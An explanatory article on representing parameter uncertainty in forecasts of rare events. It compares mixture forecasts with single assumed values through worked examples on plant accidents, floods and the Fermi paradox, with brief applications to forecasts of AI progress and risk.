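# Representing uncertainty about forecast parameters: mixtures, single assumed values and the probability of rare outcomes in AI

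## What a mixture forecast is

People usually forecast a rare event by building a model of how it could happen. The model uses numbers, called parameters, that nobody knows well, such as the failure rate of a valve, the growth rate of an economy, or the strength with which AI research speeds up further AI research. To make a single-value forecast, which statisticians also call a plug-in estimate, a forecaster picks one value for a poorly known parameter, usually the most likely one, and computes as if it were true. To make a mixture forecast, the forecaster computes the probability of the event under each of several values and averages the results, weighting each by how credible its value is. The two methods often give similar answers for common events, but for rare ones they can differ by a factor of a hundred.

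Suppose an engineer wants the probability of a serious accident at a plant next year. She is 90% confident that the design is sound, in which case the risk is 1 in 10,000. She gives the other 10% to a hidden flaw that would make the risk 1 in 10. The likeliest value is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%, and a single-value forecast stops there. The mixture gives

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00009 + 0.01 = 0.01009,

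or 1.009%, about a hundred times the likeliest value.

The possibility the engineer thinks improbable accounts for 99.1% of that figure. If the risk in a sound plant were really one in a million, the answer would only drop from 1.009% to 1.000%. If she gave the flaw 5% instead of 10%, the answer would roughly halve. So she should focus on estimating how likely the flaw is and how bad it would be, because refining the estimate she already trusts would barely change the answer. A single assumed value can also give too high a probability, depending on the shape of the model.

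### The formula and its parts

Each possibility in the average is a component. Its weight is the probability that the forecaster gives to that component being the right one. The components must not overlap and must between them cover everything the forecaster takes to be possible, so the weights sum to 1. With E for the event, k for a component and w_k for its weight, the mixture probability is

P(E) = sum over k of w_k × P(E given k).

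This is the ordinary law of total probability. It requires attaching a probability to a probability, which has bothered theorists because a probability already expresses someone's uncertainty. The decision analyst Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, treated the unknown as a definitive number that you would adopt as your probability if you knew it. Mosleh and Bier (1996), in *Uncertainty about probability*, distinguished two cases. Uncertainty about a probability makes sense when it comes from uncertainty about an underlying fact on which the probability depends, such as whether a plant has a flaw. When it comes only from a person's inability to settle on a figure, they found that it does not fit the standard axioms. A good component therefore describes a state of the world, such as "the design has a flaw", and not just a doubt about the forecast, such as "maybe my number is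 too low".

Most parameters can take any value in a range. The sum then becomes an integral, with f(θ) as the density that spreads the weight over the values θ of the parameter:

P(E) = ∫ P(E given θ) f(θ) dθ.

Few such integrals have a closed-form solution, so analysts estimate them by Monte Carlo simulation. They draw a parameter value at random from f, compute the probability of the event given that value, repeat this many times and average the probabilities.

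In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) calculated a mixture forecast for a very simple structure, which fails when the load on it exceeds its resistance. Resistance follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and load follows another with mean 20 and standard deviation 4. With those four parameters fixed, the failure probability is 0.267%. To represent uncertainty about the parameters, they then gave each one a lognormal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal curve), with its mean at the original value and a standard deviation of a fifth of that value. Over a million draws, the failure probability averaged 2.2%, about eight times the result with fixed parameters. The parameters' means had not changed, so the whole increase came from the spread. The failure probability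 was close to zero in most draws and several percent or more in a minority. The middle 95% of draws ranged from about 2 in 100 million to 16%.

### Values of one parameter, and whole models

All four unknowns in that example belong to one model, in which failure means load exceeding resistance, and that model could also be wrong. Li and colleagues point out that both the rule that defines failure and the parameters can be uncertain, but they study only the parameters.

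The formula doesn't care which kind of component it averages, but the forecaster should. Here is an invented case. The question is whether AI progress will become ten times faster within a year. In model A the supply of computer chips sets the pace of progress; in model B, AI systems that improve AI set it. The forecaster gives A 70% and B 30%. Inside A she gives 80% to a parameter value that makes the jump 0.1% likely and 20% to one that makes it 2% likely, which averages to 0.48%. Inside B she splits her belief evenly between a value that makes the jump 2% likely and one that makes it 30% likely, which averages to 16%. The full mixture is

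0.7 × 0.0048 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.051,

or about 5%.

A forecaster who used only model A and varied its parameter would have reported 0.48%, a tenth of the full figure, because varying a parameter covers only the futures that one model allows. The growth parameter in A and the feedback parameter in B are different quantities, so no range for the first turns A into B. To account for B, the forecaster has to write it down as a second model and give it a weight.

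### Ignorance and chance variation

A mixture combines two kinds of uncertainty but keeps them separate. The plant either has the flaw or it doesn't, and the 10% expresses the engineer's ignorance of which. An inspection could change that 10% to 0% or 100%. The 1-in-10 risk in a flawed plant represents chance variation from year to year, and learning that the flaw exists doesn't change it. The technical literature calls ignorance epistemic uncertainty and chance variation aleatory (or aleatoric) uncertainty. In the formula, the weights represent the ignorance and the probabilities inside the components represent the chance variation.

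Li and colleagues also show how evidence affects the first kind of uncertainty. They updated the weights on the parameter values using five invented measurements each of resistance and load. The spread of the failure probability, relative to its average, fell by 63%, and the middle 95% now ran from 0.37% to 24%. They describe this interval as narrower because the ratio between its ends fell from several million to about 60, but the distance between the ends grew. The invented measurements showed weaker resistance and heavier loads than the starting assumptions, so the evidence moved the plausible range up even as it reduced the relative spread.

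The border between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the plant example suggests. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) similarly notes that a model that tracks more of the system may explain what a simpler model treats as noise. Radioactive decay is an exception because physical law makes its outcome random, however rich the model.

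"Reducible by evidence" also needs a qualification, because the evidence has to be of the right kind. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), a paper on machine learning, describes ignorance that no amount of data from a system's normal operating conditions can reduce, but that a single observation from outside those conditions would remove. Forecasts about AI that does its own research seem to face a similar problem. Another decade of records from human-led research might let forecasters estimate the human-led growth rate very well but give them little information about what happens once AI takes over the work.

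### Deep uncertainty

So far the forecaster has had weights to hand. The literature on long-range policy has a name for the condition in which that is exactly the trouble. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, define deep uncertainty as the condition "where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on" any or all of three things:

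1. the conceptual models that fit the forces shaping the long-term future;
2. the probability distributions that should represent uncertainty about the variables and parameters in those models;
3. the value to place on the possible outcomes.

The first item concerns the weights on whole models, and the second concerns the weights on parameter values. The third does not concern probability, so a mixture cannot resolve it.

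A rare decisive outcome is one that people judge improbable but that would settle most of what matters, such as a very sudden acceleration of AI progress or a catastrophe caused by AI. Such outcomes meet every part of the definition of deep uncertainty. None has happened, so there is no past frequency on which to base a probability. Serious people hold rival models of what drives AI progress. Even those who share a model can disagree about its parameters, and informed forecasters' middle estimates for when human-level AI will arrive differ by a decade or more. People also disagree about how to value an outcome that might be irreversible. In *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, Pilditch (2024) calls for AI policy to borrow methods built for deep uncertainty, because both the timing and the consequences of AI are uncertain and changing fast.

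Lempert and colleagues warn that a policy tuned to a single "best guess" forecast may fail when the future turns out differently. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* recommends testing policies against a wide range of plausible futures and preferring those that do tolerably well across them. A mixture also avoids relying on a single value, but it requires weights, and some analysts doubt that anyone can supply them. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, objects that people frequently invoke deep uncertainty to shut down quantification.

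### One bet, and more than one

A contract that pays $10,000 if the plant has an accident next year has a fair price of $10,000 times the mixture probability, or $100.90. A second engineer who is quite sure that the risk is 1.009% should pay the same. Her certainty and the first engineer's doubt make no difference, because the contract has only two outcomes and only the overall probability of each affects the price. The difference in certainty doesn't matter to cautious people either. They may dislike losing money more than they like winning it, but they still face the same two outcomes with the same probabilities.

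Howard argued that, in general, logical consistency requires using the mean of the possible probabilities for a single occurrence when no further information is expected. He rejected the median, which others had suggested. In the plant example the median is 0.01%, which would price the contract at $1. A dealer who sold contracts at that price on a thousand unrelated plants, each with its own 10% chance of a flaw, would collect $1,000 and should expect to pay out about $100,000. Decision theorists dispute whether a forecaster should always reduce the spread to one number, but on Howard's terms only the mean matters for a single bet.

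The spread matters again when the plant runs for more than a year or shares its design with other plants. The table compares the engineer who is sure of 1.009% with the one who holds the 90/10 mixture, assuming that any flaw stays in place.

| Outcome | Risk known to be 1.009% | 90/10 mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Accident next year | 1.009% | 1.009% |
| Accidents in both of the next two years | 0.010% | 0.10% |
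| At least one accident in 100 years | 64% | 11% |
| Accidents at three or more of ten plants of the same design next year | 0.012% | 0.70% |

In the mixture, accidents cluster. Either the plant has the flaw, and an accident within the century is almost certain, or it is sound, and the chance is only 1%. Compared with a single assumed risk, the mixture therefore makes accidents in two consecutive years ten times as likely, but a century with at least one accident much less likely. The average of the possible risks determines only the first row of the table. The probability of two accidents in two years is the average of the squared risks, and Howard showed that for n trials whose order makes no difference, the averages of the first n powers of the risk matter.

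A single accident is also evidence of the flaw, and raises the engineer's weight on it from 10% to 99%. Her probability of an accident the following year then rises from 1% to 9.9%. Howard worked through the same effect for nuclear power. If one plant fails in a group that analysts had thought safe, that can significantly raise their probability that the next one will fail.

In the last row of the table, the ten plants share a cause. The expected number of accidents is about 0.1 in both columns, but three or more in one year are 60 times more likely under the mixture. If three accidents at once would overwhelm the emergency services, the expected harm depends on the spread of the number of accidents as well as its mean. More generally, Mosleh and Bier state that uncertainty about a probability can matter to a decision whenever the expected value of what one cares about is nonlinear in that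 probability. In AI, for example, if several companies use the same method to control their systems, a flaw in the method exposes all of them together. A catastrophe that ends everything can happen only once, but each new system can create the risk again, so the row for at least one accident may be the relevant one.

Then there is the chance to learn before acting. Say an accident would cost $1 billion, and a safeguard that rules it out costs $20 million. At 1.009% the expected loss is $10.09 million, so neither engineer buys the safeguard. Now someone offers an inspection that reveals for certain whether the plant has the flaw. To the engineer who is sure of her 1.009% it is worthless. The other would buy the safeguard if the inspection found the flaw and go without it otherwise, which brings her expected cost down to $2.09 million:

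0.1 × $20 million + 0.9 × $0.1 million = $2.09 million.

She should pay up to $8 million for the inspection. Knowing whether the accident will happen would be worth $9.9 million to her, consistent with Howard's result that this knowledge is worth at least as much as knowing the event's true probability.

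## When a single assumed value gives too low or too high a probability

In the plant example, assuming the most likely value understated next year's accident risk by a factor of 100, while assuming the mean risk overstated the chance of an accident within a century by a factor of nearly six. A forecaster can usually work out the direction of such an error, and often its rough size, before running a simulation. Both depend on how the outcome's probability changes with the parameter and on which value the forecaster assumed.

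### Jensen's inequality

Let g(θ) be the probability of the outcome if the parameter's true value is θ. The mixture probability is the weighted average of g(θ).

Now picture g as a curve, with the parameter along the bottom and the probability up the side. If the curve is a straight line, an error of a given size in one direction adds as much probability as the same error in the other direction removes. The errors cancel, and the average of g equals g at the parameter's mean. If the curve bends upward (mathematicians call it convex), the gains outweigh the losses and the average is higher than g at the mean. If it bends downward (concave), the average is lower. This is Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906. In symbols, for a convex g,

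average of g(θ) ≥ g(average of θ),

and the sign turns round for a concave one.

The inequality gives only the direction. For the size, approximate the curve near the mean m by a parabola:

g(θ) ≈ g(m) + g′(m)(θ − m) + ½ g″(m)(θ − m)².

Here g′ is the slope of the curve and g″ measures how sharply it bends. Averaging over θ removes the slope term, because deviations from a mean average to zero, and turns the squared deviation into the variance. What remains is

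P ≈ g(m) + ½ g″(m) × variance.

The correction therefore depends on how sharply the curve bends at m, not on how steep it is there, and it quadruples when the parameter's standard deviation doubles. If the second derivative is hard to find, a rougher check is to average the values of g one standard deviation below and above the mean, and compare the result with g(m).

### An uncertain centre

Suppose the highest level a river reaches in a year follows a normal curve centred on 3 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the town beside it has a wall 7 metres high. To flood the town, the water has to rise 4 standard deviations above the centre, which has a probability of 0.003% a year, about 1 in 32,000.

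But the town's engineers don't know the centre exactly. Their belief about it follows another normal curve, also centred on 3 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The variances add, so their forecast for next year's level has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41 metres. The wall is now 4/1.41 = 2.83 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of a flood is 0.23%, or 1 in 430. That is 74 times the single-value figure, although the mean is still 3 metres. About 60% of the flood probability comes from the possibility that the centre is above 5 metres, which the engineers think is only 2.3% likely.

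The parabola formula gets the direction right but badly underestimates the size. It gives 0.030%, which is nine times the single-value figure but still far too low, because the curve bends more and more sharply as the centre nears the wall and a parabola fitted at 3 metres misses this. The two-point check gives 0.068%, which is closer but also too low. If the engineers' uncertainty about the centre were only 25 centimetres, the formula would give 0.0048% against an exact 0.0052%. The formula estimates the size well when the parameter's spread is small compared with the distance over which the curve changes shape. When the spread is wide, it is best to use the formula only for the direction and to find the size by simulation.

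Uncertainty about the centre also lowers some probabilities. The chance that the river rises above 2 metres at some point in the year is 84% with a known centre and 76% with the uncertain one. As the centre rises, the chance of passing any given level follows an S-shaped curve, which bends upward below 50% and downward above it. Averaging therefore pulls both low and high probabilities towards 50%. Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, describe this pull in clinical prediction models, which commonly convert a patient's characteristics into log-odds and then into a risk. With an uncertainty of one unit of log-odds, a plug-in risk of 1% becomes 1.6% and one of 99% becomes 98.4%. In simulations with small and medium samples, they found that using the averaged risk improved treatment decisions as much as collecting a noticeably larger sample would have.

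### An uncertain spread

Suppose instead that the engineers know the centre but not the spread. They give equal weight to standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which average to the original 1 metre. If the standard deviation is 0.5 metres, the wall is 8 standard deviations away and a flood is practically impossible. If it is 1.5 metres, the wall is 2.67 standard deviations away and the probability of a flood is 0.38%. The mixture gives half of that, 0.19%, which is about 60 times the single-value forecast.

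Lower walls give a different picture:

| Height of wall | Centre 3 m, spread 1 m | Centre uncertain by 1 m | Spread either 0.5 m or 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 15.9% | 24.0% | 13.8% |
| 5 m | 2.3% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| 6 m | 0.135% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 7 m | 0.003% | 0.23% | 0.19% |

At 4 metres, allowing for uncertainty about the spread lowers the probability of a flood, because the narrow curve reduces it from 16% to 2% while the wide curve raises it only to 25%. For a normal curve, a small uncertainty about the spread lowers the probability of exceeding a level between the centre and 1.41 standard deviations above it, and raises the probability of exceeding any higher level.

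*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) divides the bell curve by how uncertainty about its spread changes the probability of each region. The centre and the tails become more likely, and the "shoulders" between them become less likely. When the spread of a normal curve is slightly uncertain, the shoulders run from about 0.66 to 2.14 standard deviations on either side of the centre. A forecaster who adds uncertainty to be cautious may therefore give a lower probability to an event in the shoulders.

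The engineers would also underestimate the probability of an extreme flood if they widened a single normal curve to match the variance of the two-spread mixture, which is 1.25 (the average of 0.25 and 2.25). That curve gives a 7-metre flood a probability of 0.017%, an eleventh of the mixture's figure. The mixture has fat tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are more likely than under a normal curve with the same variance.

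Student's t is the best-known curve of this family. It is a mixture of normal curves in which the precision (one divided by the variance) follows a gamma distribution, a skewed curve over positive numbers. Statisticians use it when they estimate a mean and a standard deviation from a few observations. If the engineers had five years of river data and no other information, the chance of next year's peak exceeding the sample mean by more than four sample standard deviations would be 1.1% rather than 0.003%, because both the centre and the spread would be uncertain.

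*Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2019) extends the uncertainty beyond the spread. Any estimate has an error rate, which is itself an estimate with its own error rate, and so on. In the paper's model, each layer of uncertainty multiplies the standard deviation σ by either 1 + ε or 1 − ε, with equal probability, so n layers produce 2ⁿ branches. The river with two possible spreads is one layer with ε = 0.5. If ε stays the same at every layer, the variance is σ²(1 + ε²)ⁿ, which grows without limit as layers are added.

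How much this matters depends on the error rate, ε. With five layers and an error rate of 10%, passing 3 standard deviations becomes 2.7 times as likely as under the plain normal curve, and passing 5 becomes 146 times as likely. With an error rate of 1%, these probabilities rise by 1.7% and 15.5%. A recalculation shows that the paper's two tables swap the labels for these error rates. *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past* (Taleb, 2012) had already claimed that nested errors invariably lead to fat tails. Even if they do, the effect on a forecast at 3 standard deviations can be small. The error rate can also shrink from layer to layer. If it starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its size each time, the variance rises by only 23% in the limit, though the average fourth power of the deviations, which is far more sensitive to extremes, more than triples. Taleb and Cirillo accept that a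 forecaster has to stop adding layers somewhere, and ask only that the forecaster declare the stopping point as a subjective choice.

Their derivation of Student's t exaggerates the far tail. Many small independent errors give the precision a roughly lognormal distribution, but the resulting integral has no closed-form solution, so they replace the lognormal with a gamma distribution. The gamma puts more weight on precision near zero, which is where extreme outcomes come from. They present the gamma as the cautious substitute because its right-hand tail is thinner, but that tail covers high precision, where the curve is narrow. Their general point still holds, because the lognormal version also has fatter tails than the normal curve.

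Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, simulated the usual way of estimating extremes. They repeatedly drew 50 annual values from a known distribution of extremes and fitted the parameters by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the data most probable. They then used the single fitted curve to estimate the level that should be passed once in 200 years. New values passed that level in more than 1 year in 100, over twice the intended rate, even though the fit used the right family of curves. A government with 1,000 flood defences, each built by this method to have a 1% chance of failing in any year, should expect more than ten failures a year. When Jewson and colleagues allowed for parameter uncertainty in the temperature record at De Bilt in the Netherlands, the estimated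 waiting time for a heatwave like that of 2018 became shorter.

Someone forecasting AI would be glad to have fifty annual values and a known family of curves.

### Repeated exposure

For a risk that recurs, the curve bends the other way. Say a yearly risk is either 0 or 2%, with equal weight, so that its mean is 1%. If it were certainly 1%, the chance of at least one event in a century would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

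The mixture gives

½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) = ½ × 87% = 43%.

Here the single value gives too high a probability. The chance of at least one event in n years is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the yearly risk. This chance rises more slowly as q increases, because an event that is already likely can't become much more likely. Over a century, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% adds 23 percentage points, while lowering it to zero removes 63. The parabola formula gives a good approximation in this case. With g″ = −n(n − 1)(1 − q)ⁿ⁻², which is about −3,700 at q = 0.01, and a variance of 0.0001, it gives 63% − 18% = 45%.

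*Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) gives an exact result for two trials. If the risk per trial has mean m, the chance of no event in either trial is (1 − m)² plus the variance of the risk. Uncertainty about the risk therefore lowers the chance of at least one event by that variance. In a worked example with m at about 42%, averaging over the uncertainty gives a 37.5% chance of no event, against 34% for the plug-in calculation, which uses m alone.

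The effect builds up slowly. Over ten years, the same mixture gives 9.1% and the certain 1% gives 9.6%, a difference few forecasters would notice. The difference becomes large only over periods long enough to make an event nearly certain if the dangerous possibility is true. By then the forecaster will have seen many years without an event, each of which is a reason to move some weight towards the zero-risk component.

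### Straight lines and skewed beliefs

The simplest case is an accident at the plant next year. The parameter θ is the yearly risk, which is also the outcome's probability, so g(θ) = θ is a straight line and assuming the mean gives exactly the same answer as the mixture. The hundredfold error came entirely from assuming the most likely value, which was also the median (the value with half the weight on either side) and was far below the mean.

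Using the median as the single assumed value gives too low a probability whenever beliefs about the risk have a long tail to the right. In a lognormal distribution, the mean equals the median multiplied by exp(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation of the parameter's natural logarithm. The mean is 1.27 times the median if one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 2, 1.8 times for a factor of 3, and 14 times for a factor of 10. So an analyst whose median for a yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, "give or take an order of magnitude", should put next year's risk at about 0.14% instead of 0.01%. People tend to think about rare events in orders of magnitude, so their middle estimate is usually nearer to a median than to a mean.

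The total error therefore has two parts. With a for the value that the forecaster assumed,

P − g(a) = [P − g(m)] + [g(m) − g(a)].

The bracket with P comes from the bend in the curve, and the other comes from assuming a value other than the mean. They can have opposite effects, as they do for the plant over a century. The chance of at least one accident was 11% under the mixture and 64% under the mean risk, so the bend makes a forecast that assumes the mean 53 percentage points too high. Assuming the likeliest risk instead lowers the forecast by 63 points, to 1%, which is 10 points too low. Saying that a single-value forecast was too low is therefore incomplete without saying which value was assumed.

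### Dissolving the Fermi Paradox

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues why nobody had seen any sign of extraterrestrials. The galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life at each seems to imply many civilizations, but astronomers have found none. Some proposed explanations, such as that the others are hiding or that they all destroy themselves, are hard to believe because they have to apply to practically every civilization. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that there was never much to explain, because people expected other civilizations as a result of forecasting with a single assumed value for each uncertain parameter.

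Sandberg and colleagues start with a toy example in which nine unknown factors multiply together to give the probability that intelligent life arises at a given star. The factors are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. A forecaster who uses the middle value, 0.1, for each gets 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. With 100 billion stars in the galaxy, the expected number of inhabited ones is then 100, and the probability that all of them are empty is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when Sandberg and colleagues drew the nine factors at random many times, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time, which is more than 42 orders of magnitude higher than the single-value estimate.

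The mathematics is the same as for repeated exposure, with stars in place of years. The expected number of inhabited stars is 100 in both calculations, since the means of independent factors multiply. But that average depends on a minority of high draws. The median draw gives about 9 inhabited stars, and about a quarter of draws give an expected number below 1, which makes an empty galaxy likely. The uncertainty in each factor is modest and symmetric, but the uncertainty in the product of all nine is large and skewed.

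The real calculation uses the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate N, the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way. In one of their two versions, Sandberg and colleagues gathered dozens of earlier calculations, in which N ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million. They then drew one of the published values for each factor at random, multiplied the seven values, and repeated this many times. The median of N was 100 and the mean 53 million, so the literature is optimistic. Even so, 30% of the results had N below 1, and 10% had N below 10⁻¹⁰, the level at which Sandberg and colleagues count humanity as alone in the observable universe.

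N is an expected number, so a value below 1 doesn't strictly mean that the galaxy is empty. Given N, the probability of an empty galaxy is about e⁻ᴺ. Averaging that over the distribution of N changed the answer by only about 1%, so the paper uses the simpler measure, the probability that N is below 1.

In the other version they set the ranges themselves:

| Factor | Range or distribution |
|---|---|
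| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per system with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Share of habitable planets where life begins | from a lognormal rate with a median of 1 event per planet |
| Share of those that develop intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| Share of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

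Six of the factors follow log-uniform distributions, which give equal probability to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio. Sandberg and colleagues modelled the origin of life differently because so little is known about it. Its rate depends on how long suitable conditions last, how much suitable material there is and how often that material turns into something living. They put the combined uncertainty at 200 orders of magnitude or more. They gave the rate a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, and converted it into a share of planets with the formula 1 − e⁻ʳᵃᵗᵉ. In most draws that share is extremely close to either 0 or 1.

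With these ranges, the mean of N is 27 million, the median is 0.32, and the probability that N is below 1 is 52%. A forecaster would expect either to find many civilizations in the galaxy or to be alone in it, depending on whether they reported the mean or the median.

All of this concerns what someone should have expected before looking at the sky. Sandberg and colleagues then updated the distribution on several versions of the evidence that nobody has turned up:

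| Basis of the estimate | Alone in the Milky Way | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimates, before updating | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges, before updating | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization among 1,000 stars searched | 53% | 39% |
| None within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilization in a survey of galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlement has ever reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

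The failure to detect signals hardly changes the estimate, because people have searched so little so far. The absence of alien settlers changes it a great deal, if one accepts that a long-lived civilization would have spread. These updates mostly affect the factor with the widest range, the share of planets where life begins. Its median falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of civilizations falls by a factor of 2 at most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the apparent absence of other civilizations is mainly evidence that life seldom starts, and only weak evidence that civilizations soon die out.

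The result depends heavily on the range for the origin of life, as they say. Even with every other factor fixed at its most optimistic published value, that uncertainty alone gives a 41% chance that N is below 1. Lumina, the company behind the modelling software Analytica, rebuilt the model in *Where is everybody?* and called this range implausibly large. Assuming instead that life starts on a fixed 16% of habitable planets lowered the chance of being alone in the galaxy to 17%, and a moderate distribution for the share gave 23%. The change matters even more for the claim about the observable universe. With the share fixed at 16%, the lowest possible values of all the other factors multiply to about 1.6 in a million, far above 10⁻¹⁰, so being alone in the observable universe becomes impossible in the model. The claim about the universe therefore depends on a single range that nobody can check,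 while the claim about the galaxy holds up fairly well under different assumptions.

Lumina also got 48% where the paper reports 52%, and couldn't find out why. The likely reason is that Lumina entered the standard deviation of 50 in natural-log units, which is about 22 orders of magnitude, while the paper's text gives 50 orders of magnitude. Using the larger figure brings the answer back to 52%. This difference of 28 orders of magnitude in the most important input moved the result by only 4 percentage points because, once a factor is practically always 0 or 1, widening its range further has little effect on the chance of being alone in the galaxy. Lumina failed to reproduce the paper's update on the absence of settlement, so the 99.6% and 85% deserve less confidence than the figures before updating.

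When the rebuilt model uses the median of each factor as a single value, N is 2,000 and the chance of being alone is 0%, compared with 48% for the mixture. This difference illustrates the paper's argument. Lumina also ran a variant from the paper that splits the rate at which life begins into time, volume and rate per volume, each with its own range. In that variant, the medians multiply to an N of 10⁻⁶⁶, so the single-value forecast is a 100% chance of being alone, and the mixture lowers it to 84%. Allowing for uncertainty moved both forecasts away from certainty, and the direction depended on whether the medians gave 0% or 100%.

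Forecasts of AI catastrophes that would require several steps multiply uncertain factors in much the same way, and one essay on AI risk applies the Fermi method directly.

### "More uncertainty means more risk"

People sometimes reduce the examples of the river wall with a known centre and the toy galaxy to the slogan "the less you know, the higher the risk". Taleb and Cirillo come close to saying this. They imagine someone who gives a probability of exactly zero and, when asked how they know, says they estimated it. An estimate has an error, so the probability must be higher than zero, and they conclude that "such uncertainty raises probability".

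Allowing for error raises an estimate of zero, because a probability can't be negative, and lowers an estimate of 100%, because a probability can't go higher. An estimate of 30% that is equally likely to be a point too high or a point too low is still 30% on average.

Uncertainty also cannot raise the probability of every outcome, because the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't sum to 1. In the toy galaxy, uncertainty made emptiness more likely and company less likely, and either could count as the risk, depending on whether one wants aliens to exist. Defining "risk" as the probability of the bad outcome doesn't make the slogan true, because the effect of uncertainty on a probability doesn't depend on which outcome is bad. For example, if a dam will probably fail within the century unless someone repairs it, uncertainty about the yearly risk may well lower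 the probability that it fails in that time.

If the assumed value makes an event nearly impossible and other plausible values make it much more likely, the mixture will give the event a higher probability than the assumed value does, because a probability close to zero can barely fall. Many rare, decisive outcomes fit this description. For example, a tenfold acceleration of AI progress within a year may be nearly impossible at a forecaster's preferred parameter value and quite likely at another value she can't exclude. If she is 99% sure that no such acceleration will come, her uncertainty about the parameter should make her less sure.

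Before simulating anything, it helps to compute the outcome's probability at a low, a middle and a high value of the parameter, and to check whether the middle value is really the mean. If the three probabilities are 0.001%, 0.01% and 5%, a forecast that uses only the middle value is almost certainly too low. If they are 5%, 60% and 70%, it is probably too high.

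## Choosing the components, their ranges and their weights

Because each component adds its weight times its own probability of the outcome, a 1% weight on a state of the world in which the outcome has a 50% chance adds half a percentage point to the forecast. A component can never add more than its weight, which means that a 0.01% possibility hardly matters to a forecast of 1%, however alarming it is. With that rule in mind, a forecaster can build a mixture in six steps:

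1. Name the parameter on which the outcome turns.
2. List the rival models and values, with a reason for each.
3. Decide whether each component needs a single value or a distribution.
4. Set the ranges and their shapes.
5. Set the weights.
6. Look for components that count the same evidence twice.

The engineers in the earlier example of the town with the 7-metre wall might have four accounts of the river. For simplicity, we assume that only one can be right.

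| Account of the river | Weight | Chance of a flood next year | Adds (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record is a fair guide (centre 3 m, spread 1 m) | 60% | 0.003% | 0.002 |
| Forest clearance has raised the centre to 4 m | 20% | 0.135% | 0.027 |
| The gauge broke in the worst floods, and the true spread is 1.5 m | 19% | 0.38% | 0.073 |
| A dam upstream is close to failing | 1% | 50% | 0.5 |

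The total is 0.60%, and the dam accounts for five-sixths of it. If the engineers had left the dam out because they thought it unlikely, their forecast would have been about 0.10%.

### Parameters and rivals

To find out which parameter matters most, a forecaster can fix one uncertain input at a time at its central value, let the others vary, and see how much the forecast changes. *Decision-making under model misspecification* (2026), a study of climate policy, does this for three inputs: how strongly temperature responds to total emissions, how costly it is to cut emissions, and how much damage warming causes. For a rare outcome, it is important to track the change in the tail probability, because the median can miss it. The engineers, for example, could ignore the dam and barely change their median forecast of the river's level.

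Each rival model then needs a reason, preferably one that somebody could check. A claim that the gauge broke in the worst floods helps in choosing a weight, because old newspapers would mention the floods, but a general suspicion that the river is more variable than we think does not. Lists of rival models are usually too short. *New priorities for climate science and climate economics in the 2020s* warns that predictions built on a limited set of models and observations can understate the true uncertainty, and suggests running models over much wider ranges of their physical parameters to find other possible outcomes. Some forecasters also add a catch-all component for the possibility that every model on the list is wrong.

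A single value is enough for a component that describes a definite state, such as a treaty being in force, or when the outcome's probability hardly varies across the plausible values. It can mislead when the outcome depends on a threshold. Suppose an event happens only if some parameter exceeds 2, and one model's best estimate is 1.5. If the forecast uses only that estimate, the model adds nothing to the event's probability. But if the uncertainty around the estimate is lognormal, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the event has a 24% probability under the same model.

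### The shape of a range

"Somewhere between 1 and 100" is an incomplete statement of belief, and the table shows three ways to complete it. The lognormal has 1 to 100 as its 90% interval, which leaves 5% of the probability below the range and 5% above it.

| Shape | Mean | Above 10 | Above 50 | Above 100 | Above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50.5 | 91% | 51% | 0 | 0 |
| Log-uniform | 21.5 | 50% | 15% | 0 | 0 |
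| Lognormal | 26.6 | 50% | 12.5% | 5% | 0.05% |

In this case, the uniform distribution implies 91% confidence that the quantity is above 10, which is a strong opinion for someone who only knows it to within a factor of a hundred. People often choose the uniform because it seems to assume the least, but when the uncertainty is about the order of magnitude, a log-uniform or lognormal distribution is usually closer to what the forecaster believes. The choice between those two depends on the question, because the log-uniform makes a value above 50 slightly more likely, but only the lognormal allows a value above 100.

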